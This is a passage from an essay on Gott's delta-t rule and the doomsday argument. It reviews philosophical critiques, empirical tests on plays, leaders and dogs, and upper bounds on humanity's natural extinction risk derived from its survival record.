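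$$P\big(T\ge(1+Y)t\mid t\big)=\int_{(1+Y)t}^{\infty}\frac{t}{T^2}\,dT=\frac{1}{1+Y}$$

Buch objected to the rule because the probabilities in its prior add up to infinity rather than one. Gott answered that the posterior probabilities do add up to one, and Caves agrees with him on that point.

Caves objects to a different step. A visitor to the imaginary town finds an eight-year-old shop and wants to know whether it is the kind that lasts 10 years or the kind that lasts 100. Three short-lived shops are started for every long-lived one. A short-lived shop is ten times as likely as a long-lived one to be eight years old when the visitor finds it, so Buch's method multiplies the 3 to 1 odds by ten and gives odds of 30 to 1 that the shop is short-lived. But the town has only three short-lived eight-year-old shops for each long-lived one, so the correct odds are 3 to 1. The method leaves out the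 fact that a random visitor is more likely to come across a long-lived shop, because it stays in business ten times as long. Among all the shops in business, the odds that one is short-lived are only 3 to 10, and multiplying those by ten gives the correct 3 to 1.

The self-indication assumption produces the same cancellation for birth ranks. The assumption is uncontroversial for shops because the visitor really could have walked into any of them.

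With this correction, the prior that produces Gott's rule is proportional to 1/*T*², which makes a lifetime between 1 and 10 years ten times as probable as one between 10 and 100. Long-lived things are more likely to be found in progress, so the two ranges are equally probable among things now in progress. Both derivations thus assume no particular time scale, but for different groups of things. Before any observation, multiplying every lifetime by the same factor leaves the 1/*T* prior unchanged. With the 1/*T*² prior, nothing changes for things already in progress when their past and future durations are multiplied by the same factor.

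The difference matters because a person who starts from 1/*T* and updates as Caves requires gets no forecast. Their posterior is still proportional to 1/*T*, so it gives infinite probability to lifetimes beyond any limit.

Caves accepts that Gott's rule is the best option when a person can't identify any time scale, but he thinks people usually can. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Its staff and readers change over a human lifetime, so he tries death rates based on 60 years.

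| Assumed death rate | Chance of another 123 years | Chance of another 492 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 50% | 20% |
| Falls with age, with a 60-year scale | 31% | 2.9% |
| Constant at 1 in 60 per year | 13% | 0.03% |

Caves uses these figures to show how much the forecast depends on assumptions about lifetimes, but he doesn't insist on them. He offers no such table for humanity, whose survival he thinks probably depends on what people do now and in the future.

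Gott answers that he uses the 1/*T* prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks there is none. He illustrates this with a problem from Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards a tram numbered 100. If the prior for the number of trams, *n*, is proportional to 1/*n*, there is an even chance that the town has at least 200. Critics object that people are more likely to live in large towns, so someone who boards tram 100 in their home town should expect more trams than the traveller does. Gott agrees, provided the person knows the average size of towns. He calculates that if the average could be of any order of magnitude, the prior for home towns is also 1/*n*.

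That calculation favours large towns over small ones within a country, but it doesn't favour countries with large towns. This is reasonable for trams, because everyone has a home town wherever they live. For humanity, it implies that our existence is no evidence about how long intelligent species usually last. Supporters of the self-indication assumption deny this.

Gott and Caves therefore agree about what to do when people know nothing about the time scale, but disagree about how often that happens. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure of one impact by a kilometre-sized object every 500,000 years already knows one time scale relevant to extinction.

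### The geyser park

Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, offer the fullest defence of Gott. They imagine a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. Clocks show that one geyser has been erupting for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped within a few minutes, but would be astonished if the second did. It seems reasonable to expect the older eruption to last longer, and Monton and Kierland call this change of expectation a "Gott-like shift".

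They consider Gott's appeal to a poll of observers circular, since only someone who already assumes that the observation happens at a random moment will expect the poll to support him. They prefer a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the 1/*T* prior is the only one available if the visitor's forecasts should not depend on the date of the visit or on whether time is measured in minutes or years.

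Sober advised people without data to go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that a person may need a forecast before the data arrive. They do not call Sober irrational for declining to give one, but they find it strange that he would be no more surprised to see a very old geyser stop than a new one. Sober could answer that, for all a visitor knows, nearly every geyser lasts just slightly longer than the old one has. Monton and Kierland can reply only that other possibilities seem more likely.

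The intuition may also come from ordinary causal knowledge. People expect the pyramids to last because something that has stood for thousands of years is probably sturdy. Monton and Kierland distinguish this reasoning from Gott's, which doesn't rely on causes, and admit that causal knowledge may explain part of the reaction to the geysers. If so, the geyser story supports the 1/*T* prior less than it seems to.

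They have several replies to Caves, and to Olum, who makes a similar objection. The 1/*T* prior may already describe things that exist now, in which case no further allowance for long-lived things is needed. They concede that reason alone doesn't settle whether it does. They also point out that the allowance assumes things start at random times. If every geyser that will ever exist were erupting now, a visitor would be no more likely to meet a long eruption than a short one.

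Bostrom's related condition for using Gott's method is that the observer could not have looked before the thing began or after it ended. Monton and Kierland think such cases are rather far-fetched, but humans observing their own species meet the condition exactly, because nobody could arrive to find humanity gone as a shopper can find a shop closed. The town of shops is therefore an imperfect model of human extinction. Whether to favour long histories because they contain more observers again depends on whether we add the self-indication assumption to the sampling assumption.

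Monton and Kierland also defend a weaker claim than Gott's forecast for humanity. They accept that the 1/*T* prior is wrong for marriages, because people know roughly how long marriages last, although an old marriage may still have better prospects than a new one. An older adult, however, can expect fewer remaining years than a younger one. The prior determines whether age is evidence of a long future, a short one, or neither.

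Monton and Roush had earlier argued, in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), that Gott wrongly assumes humanity will not last forever, that his argument refutes itself, and that some versions of it conflict with updating by Bayes' theorem. In January 2005, Monton added a note to the paper's web page saying he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" in the absence of other information.

His later paper with Kierland shows that the version with the 1/*T* prior does not conflict with Bayes' theorem. When an eruption is 10 minutes old, the rule gives it a one-half chance of reaching 20 minutes and a one-quarter chance of reaching 40. If it reaches 20, the chance of reaching 40 becomes one quarter divided by one half, or one half. Applying the rule afresh at that point gives the same answer. This shows that the forecasts are consistent over time, but not that they are accurate.

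### Two plays and a joint event

Weatherson argues that the rule can't be consistent when a user applies it to several things at once. Suppose one play has been running for 30 weeks and another for 10. The rule gives the older play a 75% chance of running for at least another 10 weeks, and the younger play a 50% chance. But the two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives this joint run a 50% chance of lasting another 10. The chance that the older play is still running, given that the younger one is, equals the chance of both divided by the chance of the younger:

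$$P(\text{older}\mid\text{younger})=\frac{P(\text{both})}{P(\text{younger})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}=1$$

The older play is then certain to run for as long as the younger one, and the result is the same for any two ages and any future date. Weatherson calls this absurd. The result is no more plausible for humanity and nuclear weapons. Because humanity is older, the rule would make it certain to survive for as long as the weapons exist, although people fear the weapons because they could end humanity.

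One of Weatherson's commenters replied that a joint event needs its own prior. The joint run ends as soon as either play closes, so its prior must follow from the priors for the two plays. If both of those priors have the 1/*T* form, the joint prior can't have it too. If the plays are independent, the chance that both run for another 10 weeks is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and the older play's chance is still 75% whatever happens to the younger one.

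Weatherson answered that people always know how an event is logically related to its combinations with other events. If this knowledge makes the rule inapplicable, the rule never applies. Otherwise, the rule still gives the absurd result. The commenter denied that the cases are alike, because the older play must be running during a joint run but can also run without the younger one.

The commenter is right about the mathematics. Weatherson's argument refutes the rule as Gott first presented it. That version requires only that the moment of observation is not special, and the joint run meets this condition as well as either play does. A rule that starts with an explicit prior avoids the contradiction, but anyone using it has to decide which things get the 1/*T* prior and which are combinations of other things.

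Humanity's survival looks much like a combination, since it continues only while no asteroid, war or disease ends it. Suppose someone applies the rule separately to three independent dangers, none of which has ended humanity in 200,000 years. The chance of surviving each for another 200,000 years is one in two, so the chance of surviving all three is one in eight. But applying the rule to humanity as a whole gives one in two. The commenter similarly conceded that even if the prior suits each of the many factors behind a complex event, it will be far off for the event itself.

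### Ignorance as a set of priors

Weatherson thinks that people who know very little about something should not give it a precise probability. Benétreau-Dupin develops a formal version of this idea for Gott's rule. He proposes that a person who knows nothing about how many humans will ever live should hold a set of priors and believe only what all of them support.

If the prior for the total number of humans, *N*, is proportional to 1/*N*, Gott's reasoning gives a 95% chance that the total will be no more than 20 times a person's own birth rank. For a rank of 117 billion, that limit is about 2.3 trillion. Someone who assumes that they were probably born in the first tenth of humanity, rather than at a typical rank, still gets a limit, so Benétreau-Dupin looks for the fault in the prior.

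His set contains priors proportional to 1/*N*^γ for every γ above 1. His formulas give a 95% limit of 20^(1/γ) times the person's rank, which never exceeds Gott's factor of 20. He writes instead that the limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so that the set as a whole gives no prediction. The limit would grow that way if the person updated as Caves does, without treating their rank as a random draw, because it would then be 20^(1/(γ−1)) times the rank.

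| Value of γ | Limit with a random rank, as a multiple of the rank | Limit without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 400 |
| 1.1 | 15 | 10 trillion |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 20 | No limit |

The proposal still works with a wider set of priors. Benétreau-Dupin sees no reason to exclude any prior that falls steadily towards zero, and some of these are almost flat up to enormous totals. With a prior that is flat up to 10^100, like the one Schwarz considered, the 95% limit is more than 10^95 people, even with a random rank. Priors that stay flat for longer give higher limits, so no limit holds for the whole set.

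The estimate for the next century also becomes very wide. The risk over the next 13 billion births is 19% under the prior with γ = 2, 65% under the prior with γ = 10, and about 0.05% under the prior that is flat up to 10^100. If the set contains every such prior, the risk can be almost anything between zero and one. On the decision rule that Benétreau-Dupin takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a person has to prefer one action to another only if every prior in the set favours it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a defence against asteroids would get no guidance from this set.

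Benétreau-Dupin expects that enough evidence can bring the priors closer together. But if the set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty of an early end or of a long future, no finite amount of evidence will bring them all into agreement. He allows a limit on how sharply peaked a prior can be, which removes some of the extreme priors but leaves those that stretch over ever larger totals. Excluding those too requires facts about the world, such as how long the Sun will last or what could kill everyone before then.

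## Tests on plays, political leaders and dogs

Gott applies his rule to plays and governments as well as to species, so anyone can test it by making many forecasts, waiting, and counting how often they come true. He welcomes such tests, and he began one on the day his 1993 paper appeared.

### Forty-four shows and 313 leaders

On 27 May 1993, Gott found 44 plays and musicals in the *New Yorker* that were running on and off Broadway. He phoned each theatre to ask how long the show had been open, then calculated his usual 95% range for the rest of its run. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 of the 44 had closed, all within his limits, and the other four had outlasted their lower limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, against an upper limit of 936. As of 2016, 42 shows had closed within the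 limits and two were still running, according to a passage that a commenter copied, apparently from a press article, into the forum thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017).

Gott also reports results for the 313 heads of state and government in office on the same day. By July 2003, the 95% predictions had come true for 295 and failed for 17, with one case undecided. That is a failure rate of 5.4%, close to the 5% he expected.

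The date determined which cases were on both lists, and he counted all of them, so he did not pick cases to suit the rule. The Berlin Wall is weaker evidence, because he published that forecast only after the Wall had fallen, and people rarely publish forecasts that have failed.

The results show that the rule is well calibrated across large groups like these. A rule that was right only 90% of the time would have had about a 1.5% chance of being right about all 40 shows. But Caves would have predicted the same results, because his proof supports the rule for any large group of things that began at a steady rate. He objects to using the rule once a thing's age is known. Both men expected a success rate of about 95%, so the likelihood ratio between their views is about 1, and the results don't favor Gott's. A very different result, which might have happened if most of the leaders had taken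 office in the same month, would have been evidence against the steady rate both men assumed.

### How wide limits hide mistakes

Sober compares Gott's checks to testing whether a coin is fair by tossing it a hundred times and seeing whether it lands heads between 1% and 99% of the time. A fair coin will pass, but so will almost any other. A coin weighted to land heads nine times in ten would pass 99.997% of the time.

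Many of Gott's predictions are nearly as hard to get wrong. When the British Conservatives had been in power for 14 years, three scientists used his formula to predict that the party would stay in power for between 4.3 months and 546 more years. It lost office 3.6 years later. Gott was 46.3 years old in May 1993, so the formula predicted that he would live for between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. That prediction could fail only if he died within about 14 months.

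He calculates that the 95% prediction should come true for 96% of the people alive in 1993, with most of the failures among the very young and the very old. For a one-month-old baby, the rule gives a 97.5% chance of dying within the next 39 months. Nearly all such babies live longer than that, but so few people are one month old at any time that these failures barely affect the overall rate.

Bill Clinton's presidency shows that a poor forecast can still be correct. When Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the rule predicted he would stay for between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott also calculated a range of 72 to 4,295 days from the terms of earlier presidents. A third range, which took account of election dates, term limits and the chances of death or resignation, was 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left 2,795 days later, which was within all three ranges. Gott compares his rule to a telescope that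 locates an X-ray source within a large box. A better telescope can locate the source within a smaller box without showing that the first was wrong.

That is a fair defence of the 95% range. But the same rule implied that Clinton had only a 9% chance of completing his first term, which few people familiar with American presidencies would have accepted.

A correct prediction can still be evidence against the rule that produced it. In 1996, Gott gave a 95% chance that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would not win it in the next two years but would win it before 5077. They won in 2005. Caves points out that Gott's rule gave only a 10% chance of a win by then, while assuming that all 30 major-league clubs are equally likely to win each year gives 26%. The result therefore favours the simpler assumption by a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

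Suppose institutions of a certain kind open at a steady rate, last 10 years on average, and have the same chance of closing each year regardless of their age.

| Age of the institution | Chance that Gott's 95% prediction is right | Chance of lasting at least as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 53% | 98% |
| 1 year | 98% | 90% |
| 10 years | 97% | 37% |
| 30 years | 93% | 5% |
| All ages together | 95% | 50% |

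Gott's rule gives 95% and 50% in every row. Except for very new institutions, his 95% prediction is right about 95% of the time, even where his 50% prediction is badly wrong. To reach a likelihood ratio of 100 against the rule, someone studying 30-year-old institutions would need about 860 of them, on average, if they recorded only whether each ended within the 95% limits, but about ten if they recorded whether each lasted another 30 years.

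### Caves's bet on six dogs

Caves designed a test of this sharper kind. Late in 1999, he emailed his physics department to ask about pet dogs, checked the replies, and deposited a notarised list of 24 dogs with their dates of birth in his personnel file. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its current age. Caves chose the six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott 1,000 dollars on each that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. If the rule were right, Gott would expect to gain 3,000 dollars and have an 11% chance of losing money overall.

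According to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), Gott thought the bet was biased against his theory and said, "I don't do bets." In 2008, Caves confirmed with the owners that all six dogs had died and that none had reached twice its age when the bet was offered. If the dogs' lifespans were independent, this result had a 1 in 64 chance under the rule. Anyone who knew how long dogs live would have thought it almost certain, so the result favours that knowledge over the rule by a likelihood ratio of nearly 64.

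Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. When he checked with Caves about four months after the list was made, all 24 were alive and had passed their lower limits. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough to outlive their upper limits without breaking the longevity record of 29.4 years. He therefore expected the 95% prediction to succeed for at least 22 of the 24. For a ten-year-old dog, that prediction allows anything from three more months to 390 more years.

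This reply is partly right. Caves picked the six dogs by comparing them with the other 18, and nobody can tell whether humanity is old or young compared with other intelligent species. But Gott also says that the formula should work for a reader's own dog. If that dog is 12, the formula gives it an even chance of reaching 24, which is far too high however the reader came to own it. Random selection makes the formula succeed at the expected rate across a whole group, but Gott's forecast for humanity, like the forecast for the 12-year-old dog, is about one thing whose age is known.

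The bet is still weaker evidence about humanity than about dogs. People know that dogs age and roughly how long they live, and Gott accepts that such data can produce more accurate forecasts than his. Caves showed that the rule fails when someone applies it to a dog despite that knowledge. He did not show that it fails when nobody knows anything about how long a thing is likely to last, and he recommends the rule himself then.

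### A closer look at Broadway

Sober thought that a fair test would use the rule's more detailed predictions. If Gott's date was a random moment in each show's run, it should have fallen in the first twentieth of the run for about 5% of shows, in the second twentieth for another 5%, and so on. An anonymous referee of Sober's paper made this count for the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002. Grouped into quarters, the results are:

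| Part of the run in which Gott's date fell | Number of shows |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 9 |
| Second quarter | 11 |
| Third quarter | 7 |
| Last quarter | 11 |

A random draw would put 9.5 shows in each quarter on average, and about three times in four the counts would be at least this uneven. This test is harder to pass than the 95% limits, because the rule would have failed it if most of the shows had only just opened.

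The count leaves out the six shows that were still open, each of which had run for more than eight years since Gott's date. Because they lasted so long after that date, they probably belong in the early part of the table. But even if all six fell in the first quarter, the counts would be 15, 11, 7 and 11, and a random draw would be at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

Sober suggests that perhaps the longer a Broadway show has already run, the longer it will keep running. The count can't establish even this, because the invented institutions, which gain nothing from age, would also be spread evenly across the quarters of their lives on any given day. Learning whether age helps requires comparing old shows with new ones.

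Olum made that comparison possible by collecting the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. Under the prior that Gott adopted from Buch, a run of 10 to 100 days is as probable as one of 100 to 1,000. Olum found instead that runs of around 50 to 100 days were the most common and that longer runs were much rarer. Past this peak, the number of shows fell roughly as Gott forecast, apart from a few very long runs. Olum's fitted curve gives a show past the peak about a 62% chance of running at least as long again, compared with 50% under the rule.

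The rule did much worse with new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 2.5% chance of lasting more than another 156 days, but 22% of such shows in Olum's data did. Few of the shows in Gott's sample were this new, so this had little effect on his success rate.

Olum's approach is close to the one recommended in the blog post *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007). With a large sample like the Broadway shows, a statistician would make some assumptions about how often new shows open, then look for a distribution of lifetimes that fits the data. The post expresses doubt that specialists would be impressed by Gott's assumption of a uniform distribution for each observation. The approximate match between older shows and Gott's rule is an empirical finding about the theatre that required twenty years of records.

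Gott quotes similar evidence for political leaders. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 of them and found that time already spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay. They therefore agree with Gott that leaders who have been in power longer tend to stay longer. Old dogs, by contrast, have less time left than young ones, and the age of the invented institutions makes no difference to how much longer they last.

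Sober also doubts that the rule works for repressive regimes or for barriers like the Berlin Wall. Under the rule, the Soviet Union, which was about 50 years old in 1969, had a one-in-forty chance of lasting more than another 1,950 years, and the eight-year-old Wall had the same chance of lasting more than another 312. Sober bets that far fewer than one in forty such regimes last so long, and he has similar doubts about the barriers. He is very probably right about the regimes, but he collected no data on either. His answer about the Wall also depends on his choice to compare it with barriers that governments build to separate people who share a culture. He expected the rule to have different problems with walls in general.

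### How people predict durations

*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) tested how people predict a total, such as how long something will last, from the amount so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 350 undergraduates short descriptions that included, for example, a man's age, the number of minutes a cake had been in the oven, or a film's box-office takings so far, and asked them to predict the total. They then compared the median guesses with the best predictions from real data on each kind of thing.

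The students' guesses were indistinguishable from these predictions for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and the careers of US representatives. For men aged 18, 39 or 51, the best prediction is a life of about 75 years, whereas Gott's rule would double each man's age, giving 36, 78 and 102. The model's best prediction for a film's total takings was about one and a half times its takings so far. The authors conclude that people do not use a single prior for everything, as Gott's rule would require.

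The students were less accurate about the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, where they knew the general pattern but guessed too high. When the researchers asked another group how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true figure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people may have started from the reigns of modern monarchs and not adjusted enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt. So even with an unfamiliar subject, the students seem to have borrowed a time scale from something similar instead of treating every scale as equally plausible.

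This evidence shows how people make forecasts and only indirectly supports any view of how they should. The researchers compared the guesses with a model, not with what particular films went on to earn. Their model also leaves out the correction that Caves considers essential, for the greater chance of coming across long-lasting things. For films, that correction would raise the best prediction from about 1.5 times the takings so far to about 2.7 times. Whether the correction applies to films depends on how people come to hear about a film, which the researchers did not specify in their question.

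### Testing the birth-rank argument on clubs

Leslie's sampling assumption is harder to test because it concerns a person's position among all humans. Ideally, Sober would have belonged to several species at different dates and could see which died out first. He proposed an indirect test that used organisations he had joined instead. These were the American Numismatic Association when he was a child, an orchestra when he was a teenager, a sailing club when he first came to Wisconsin and, later, the American Philosophical Association.

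Suppose that all of these began at the same time and still exist. Sober argues that Leslie's assumption predicts that the ones he joined earliest will tend to end first, so the coin collectors' organisation would tend to end before the philosophers'. He expects no such pattern unless joining an organisation somehow sets off a process that later destroys it. He did not carry out the test, because he thought the result was obvious.

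Sober is surely right about the result, but it would not count against Leslie. Imagine two equally common kinds of club, one lasting 50 years and the other 100, and a particular club that is now 45 years old. If a member's joining date is like a random draw from the club's whole life, the chance of joining in year 10 is 1/50 for a short-lived club and 1/100 for a long-lived one, and the chances are the same for year 40. Either date makes the club twice as likely to be short-lived as long-lived, so an early joiner has no more reason than a late joiner to expect it to close soon. Sober considered only organisations that still exist, to avoid the trivial point that nobody can join one after it has closed. That restriction removes the pattern he wanted to look for, even if Leslie's assumption is true.

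### A finished population of a thousand

Korb and Oliver used an imaginary population of 1,000 to test how often the birth-rank argument gives the right answer. In their view, a good method of reasoning must give more guidance than a coin toss. Bostrom replied that the members of this population had made the boldest guess they would accept at even odds. Korb and Oliver answered that in a larger population, the margin of 501 right guesses over 499 wrong ones would shrink almost to nothing.

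Bostrom is right that this misses the point, because a forecaster whose even-odds guesses came true 90% of the time would be badly calibrated. The trouble with the test is that counting alone guarantees its result.

The total number of correct guesses is of little use to someone who knows their rank, because the first 499 members are all wrong and the remaining 501 are all right. That person would want to know how often people with their rank are right, and measuring that takes many finished populations of different sizes. The frequency would depend on how common each size was, which the birth-rank argument has to take from its prior.

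In another challenge, Korb and Oliver imagined someone numbering the minutes of their life from the moment they first heard of the argument. They claimed that in the first minute, this person should expect to die before finishing the article, so every reader who finished it would be evidence against the argument. In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Bostrom replies that they forgot the prior probability of dying. If the chance of dying in the next half-hour is one in a million, a likelihood ratio of 100 raises it only to about one in 10,000, so the reader should still expect to finish the article.

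He also denies that the argument should raise the chance at all. Readers know roughly how long other people live, and this knowledge cancels the shift, just as knowing what fraction of civilisations are long-lived would cancel it for humanity. This is a good defence, but it makes the argument very hard to test. If good data on similar cases always cancel the shift, people who accept the argument will make the same forecasts as everyone else about lives, clubs and plays. Their forecasts will differ only where nobody has such data, and in those cases nobody can check who is right.

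### What a better test would need

A better test would begin as Gott's did, with a complete list of cases on a chosen date. Otherwise, a researcher can keep only the examples that fit. The physicist Willard Wells compared the survival of businesses and stage productions with that of the human race, as Popescu reported in *Apocalypse When?* (2009). Wells concluded that humanity has a half-life of 8.6 billion "people-centuries", which is a little over one century at today's population. Popescu's account of Wells's talk gives no sample sizes, ages or failed predictions, so the comparison can't count as a test. A student in the audience objected that Wells could have used many other data sets that would have contradicted him. The student named none, but the objection is hard to answer without a rule for choosing data sets in advance.

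The forecasts should also be easy to get wrong. Predicting whether each case will last at least as long again tests the rule much better than predicting that it will end within a range whose upper limit is 1,521 times its lower limit. Researchers should report the results separately for young and old cases, as Olum's data allow. If the rule gives an even chance at every age, about half the cases in each age group should last at least as long again.

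A test also needs to compare Gott's rule with a method that makes different predictions. To find out whether ignoring threats matters, the obvious comparison is with a forecaster who knows what might end each thing. Suppose that two shows have each been open for 30 days, one with full houses and the other with mostly empty seats. Gott's rule gives both an even chance of lasting another 30 days. Someone who has seen the ticket sales might give the first a 90% chance and the second 20%. If those figures are accurate and the two kinds of show are equally common, this forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.125, half the rule's 0.25.

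Gott and his critics did not compare things of the same age that faced different amounts of danger. The closest they came was Gott's treatment of Clinton, where the range that used election rules was about half as wide as the range based on age alone, and both were correct. That is a single case, and the law limited how long it could last. The tests on finished cases measured calibration and, in a few instances, accuracy at a known age, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the unchanged-estimate objection.

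Even if the rule did well on all these points, we would need some reason to think that it also works for humanity. Gott believes that his tests allow people to apply the formula with confidence when they know only how long something has lasted. The variety of his examples would be impressive if the rule had worked for every kind of thing at every age, but it failed for new shows and old dogs. Plays also differ from humanity in ways that affect the forecast. New plays open every season, and audiences can compare each one with thousands of others and are still there when it closes.

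*Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* grants that Gott's supporters have more freedom with unique cases than social scientists, who don't like to work with a sample of one. Gott's supporters can therefore make a forecast for humanity, but to judge its accuracy they need cases that can end for some of the same reasons. Other species are a better match than plays or presidents, because disease, climate change and ecological disasters can drive them extinct too.

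## What the record of survival and extinction can check

Humanity's survival is also evidence, because it would have been less likely at higher levels of risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use it to put an upper limit on the risk from natural dangers that earlier humans also faced, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and natural diseases, including any that nobody has identified. They assume that the yearly risk of extinction, μ, has stayed constant, so a species has a chance of $e^{-\mu t}$ of surviving for *t* years.

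If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be

$$e^{-200{,}000/14{,}000}=e^{-14.3}\approx 0.0000006$$

which is less than one in a million. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be $e^{-2.3}$, or about 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%.

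The calculation includes no specific threats, and its only evidence is humanity's age. But how long humanity has survived depends on the threats it has faced. If natural dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending a species each year, only about two in a billion such species would survive for 200,000 years.

The one in a million and the 10% are the chances of surviving this long under each risk, not the probabilities of the risks. Survival this long is more than a million times as likely under a negligible risk as under a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, so only someone who started out extraordinarily sure of the higher risk could still believe in it. The evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is much weaker. Someone who initially thought that risk ten times as likely as a negligible one would now think the two equally likely.

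The limits also depend on when the record begins.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Risk per century that gives a 10% chance of surviving this long | Risk per century that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
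| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The last row contains the paper's lowest limit, 1 in 870,000 a year. It applies to the genus, which survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out during the genus's two million years without ending it. Our own line of descent survived, but so did that of every other species now alive, back to the origin of life. The two-million-year record is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a single species.

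### Why Gott gets a forecast from the same age

Gott uses the same 200,000 years of human survival to assign probabilities to how much longer humanity will last, including an even chance of at least another 200,000 years. The survival calculation rules out high extinction risks but can't distinguish among low ones. Humanity had an 82% chance of lasting this long if the yearly risk was one in a million, and a 99.98% chance if it was one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, although the first risk is a thousand times as high as the second.

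To get a forecast, a person has to add a prior for μ. Suppose they consider every value equally likely. After *t* years of survival, the probability density for μ is $te^{-\mu t}$, and the chance that the future is at least *Y* times as long as the past is

$$\int_0^\infty te^{-\mu t}\,e^{-\mu Yt}\,d\mu=\frac{1}{1+Y}$$

This is exactly Gott's rule. A flat prior for the yearly risk is the same as the 1/*T*² prior for lifetimes that Caves identified. So a person can reach Gott's forecast without treating the present as a random moment, provided they thought beforehand that the yearly risk was as likely to be between 1 and 2 in 100,000 as below 1 in 100,000.

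There is no obvious reason to think that. Someone could instead give equal probability to each tenfold range of yearly risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The same record then gives a risk of about 0.009% for the next century, less than a fifth of the 0.05% from Gott's rule. But with either prior, the chance that the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 14,000 is below one in a million, so the upper limit depends much less on the prior than the forecast does.

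### Mammals and other humans

Other species can supply a prior based on evidence. Gott reports that mammal species last two million years on average and that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which means the risk of extinction is the same at every age. For a randomly chosen mammal species, he calculates a 95% range of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years. He finds it "sobering" that this range is similar to his estimate for humanity.

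The two methods give similar upper limits because humanity's age happens to be about a tenth of the average lifespan of a mammal species. At other ages, their limits would differ widely.

| Age of the species | Chance of another 200,000 years under Gott's rule | Chance with a constant risk of 1 in 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years | 9% | 90% |
| 200,000 years | 50% | 90% |
| 2 million years | 91% | 90% |

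Sober reports that the biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that, within a group of related organisms, a genus or family's chance of going extinct does not depend on how long it has existed. Gott's rule implies instead that older ones are more likely to survive.

Van Valen explained the pattern with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. Sober illustrates it with a species of bear whose survival depends on growing longer fur as the climate cools. The bears' prospects improve if they evolve faster than the climate changes and get worse if they evolve more slowly. Van Valen thought most species just keep up.

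Sober admits that this evidence concerns genera and families, not species, and that the comparisons are within groups. The second point matters more than he suggests. For example, species in one group might last a million years on average and those in another ten million, with age making no difference in either. After three million years, 5% of the first group and 74% of the second would be left. If the two groups produce new species equally often, a three-million-year-old species of unknown group has about a 94% chance of belonging to the longer-lived one. Age would then be good evidence of a long future, as Gott says, even though it made no species any safer. Van Valen's finding therefore counts against the rule only when people know which group a species belongs to, as they do for humans.

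Estimates of extinction risk still vary widely, depending on the group of species used for comparison. Those that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected for mammals run from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or about 0.0002% to 0.02% per century. Species of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have died out sooner than most mammal species. A typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. All these figures imply a risk below the upper limit of 0.1% per century estimated from our own survival.

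Modern humans are also not typical. We live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are extremely numerous, which should protect us. But we have large bodies and reproduce slowly, traits that sometimes go with a higher risk of extinction. Our ancestors probably wiped out some of the other hominins, so the hominin record may include extinctions from a cause that no longer threatens us in the same form.

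### Checking the limit against known hazards

Geological evidence could have contradicted the survival limit. If geologists had found that some type of event deadly enough to kill everyone happened every few thousand years, humanity's survival would have been hard to explain. But asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the vast lava floods linked to mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

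Only volcanoes come close to the limit. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower. It does exceed 1 in 87,000.) At that rate, our species has lived through about twelve such eruptions. If each had a one in five chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 7% chance of surviving them all. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

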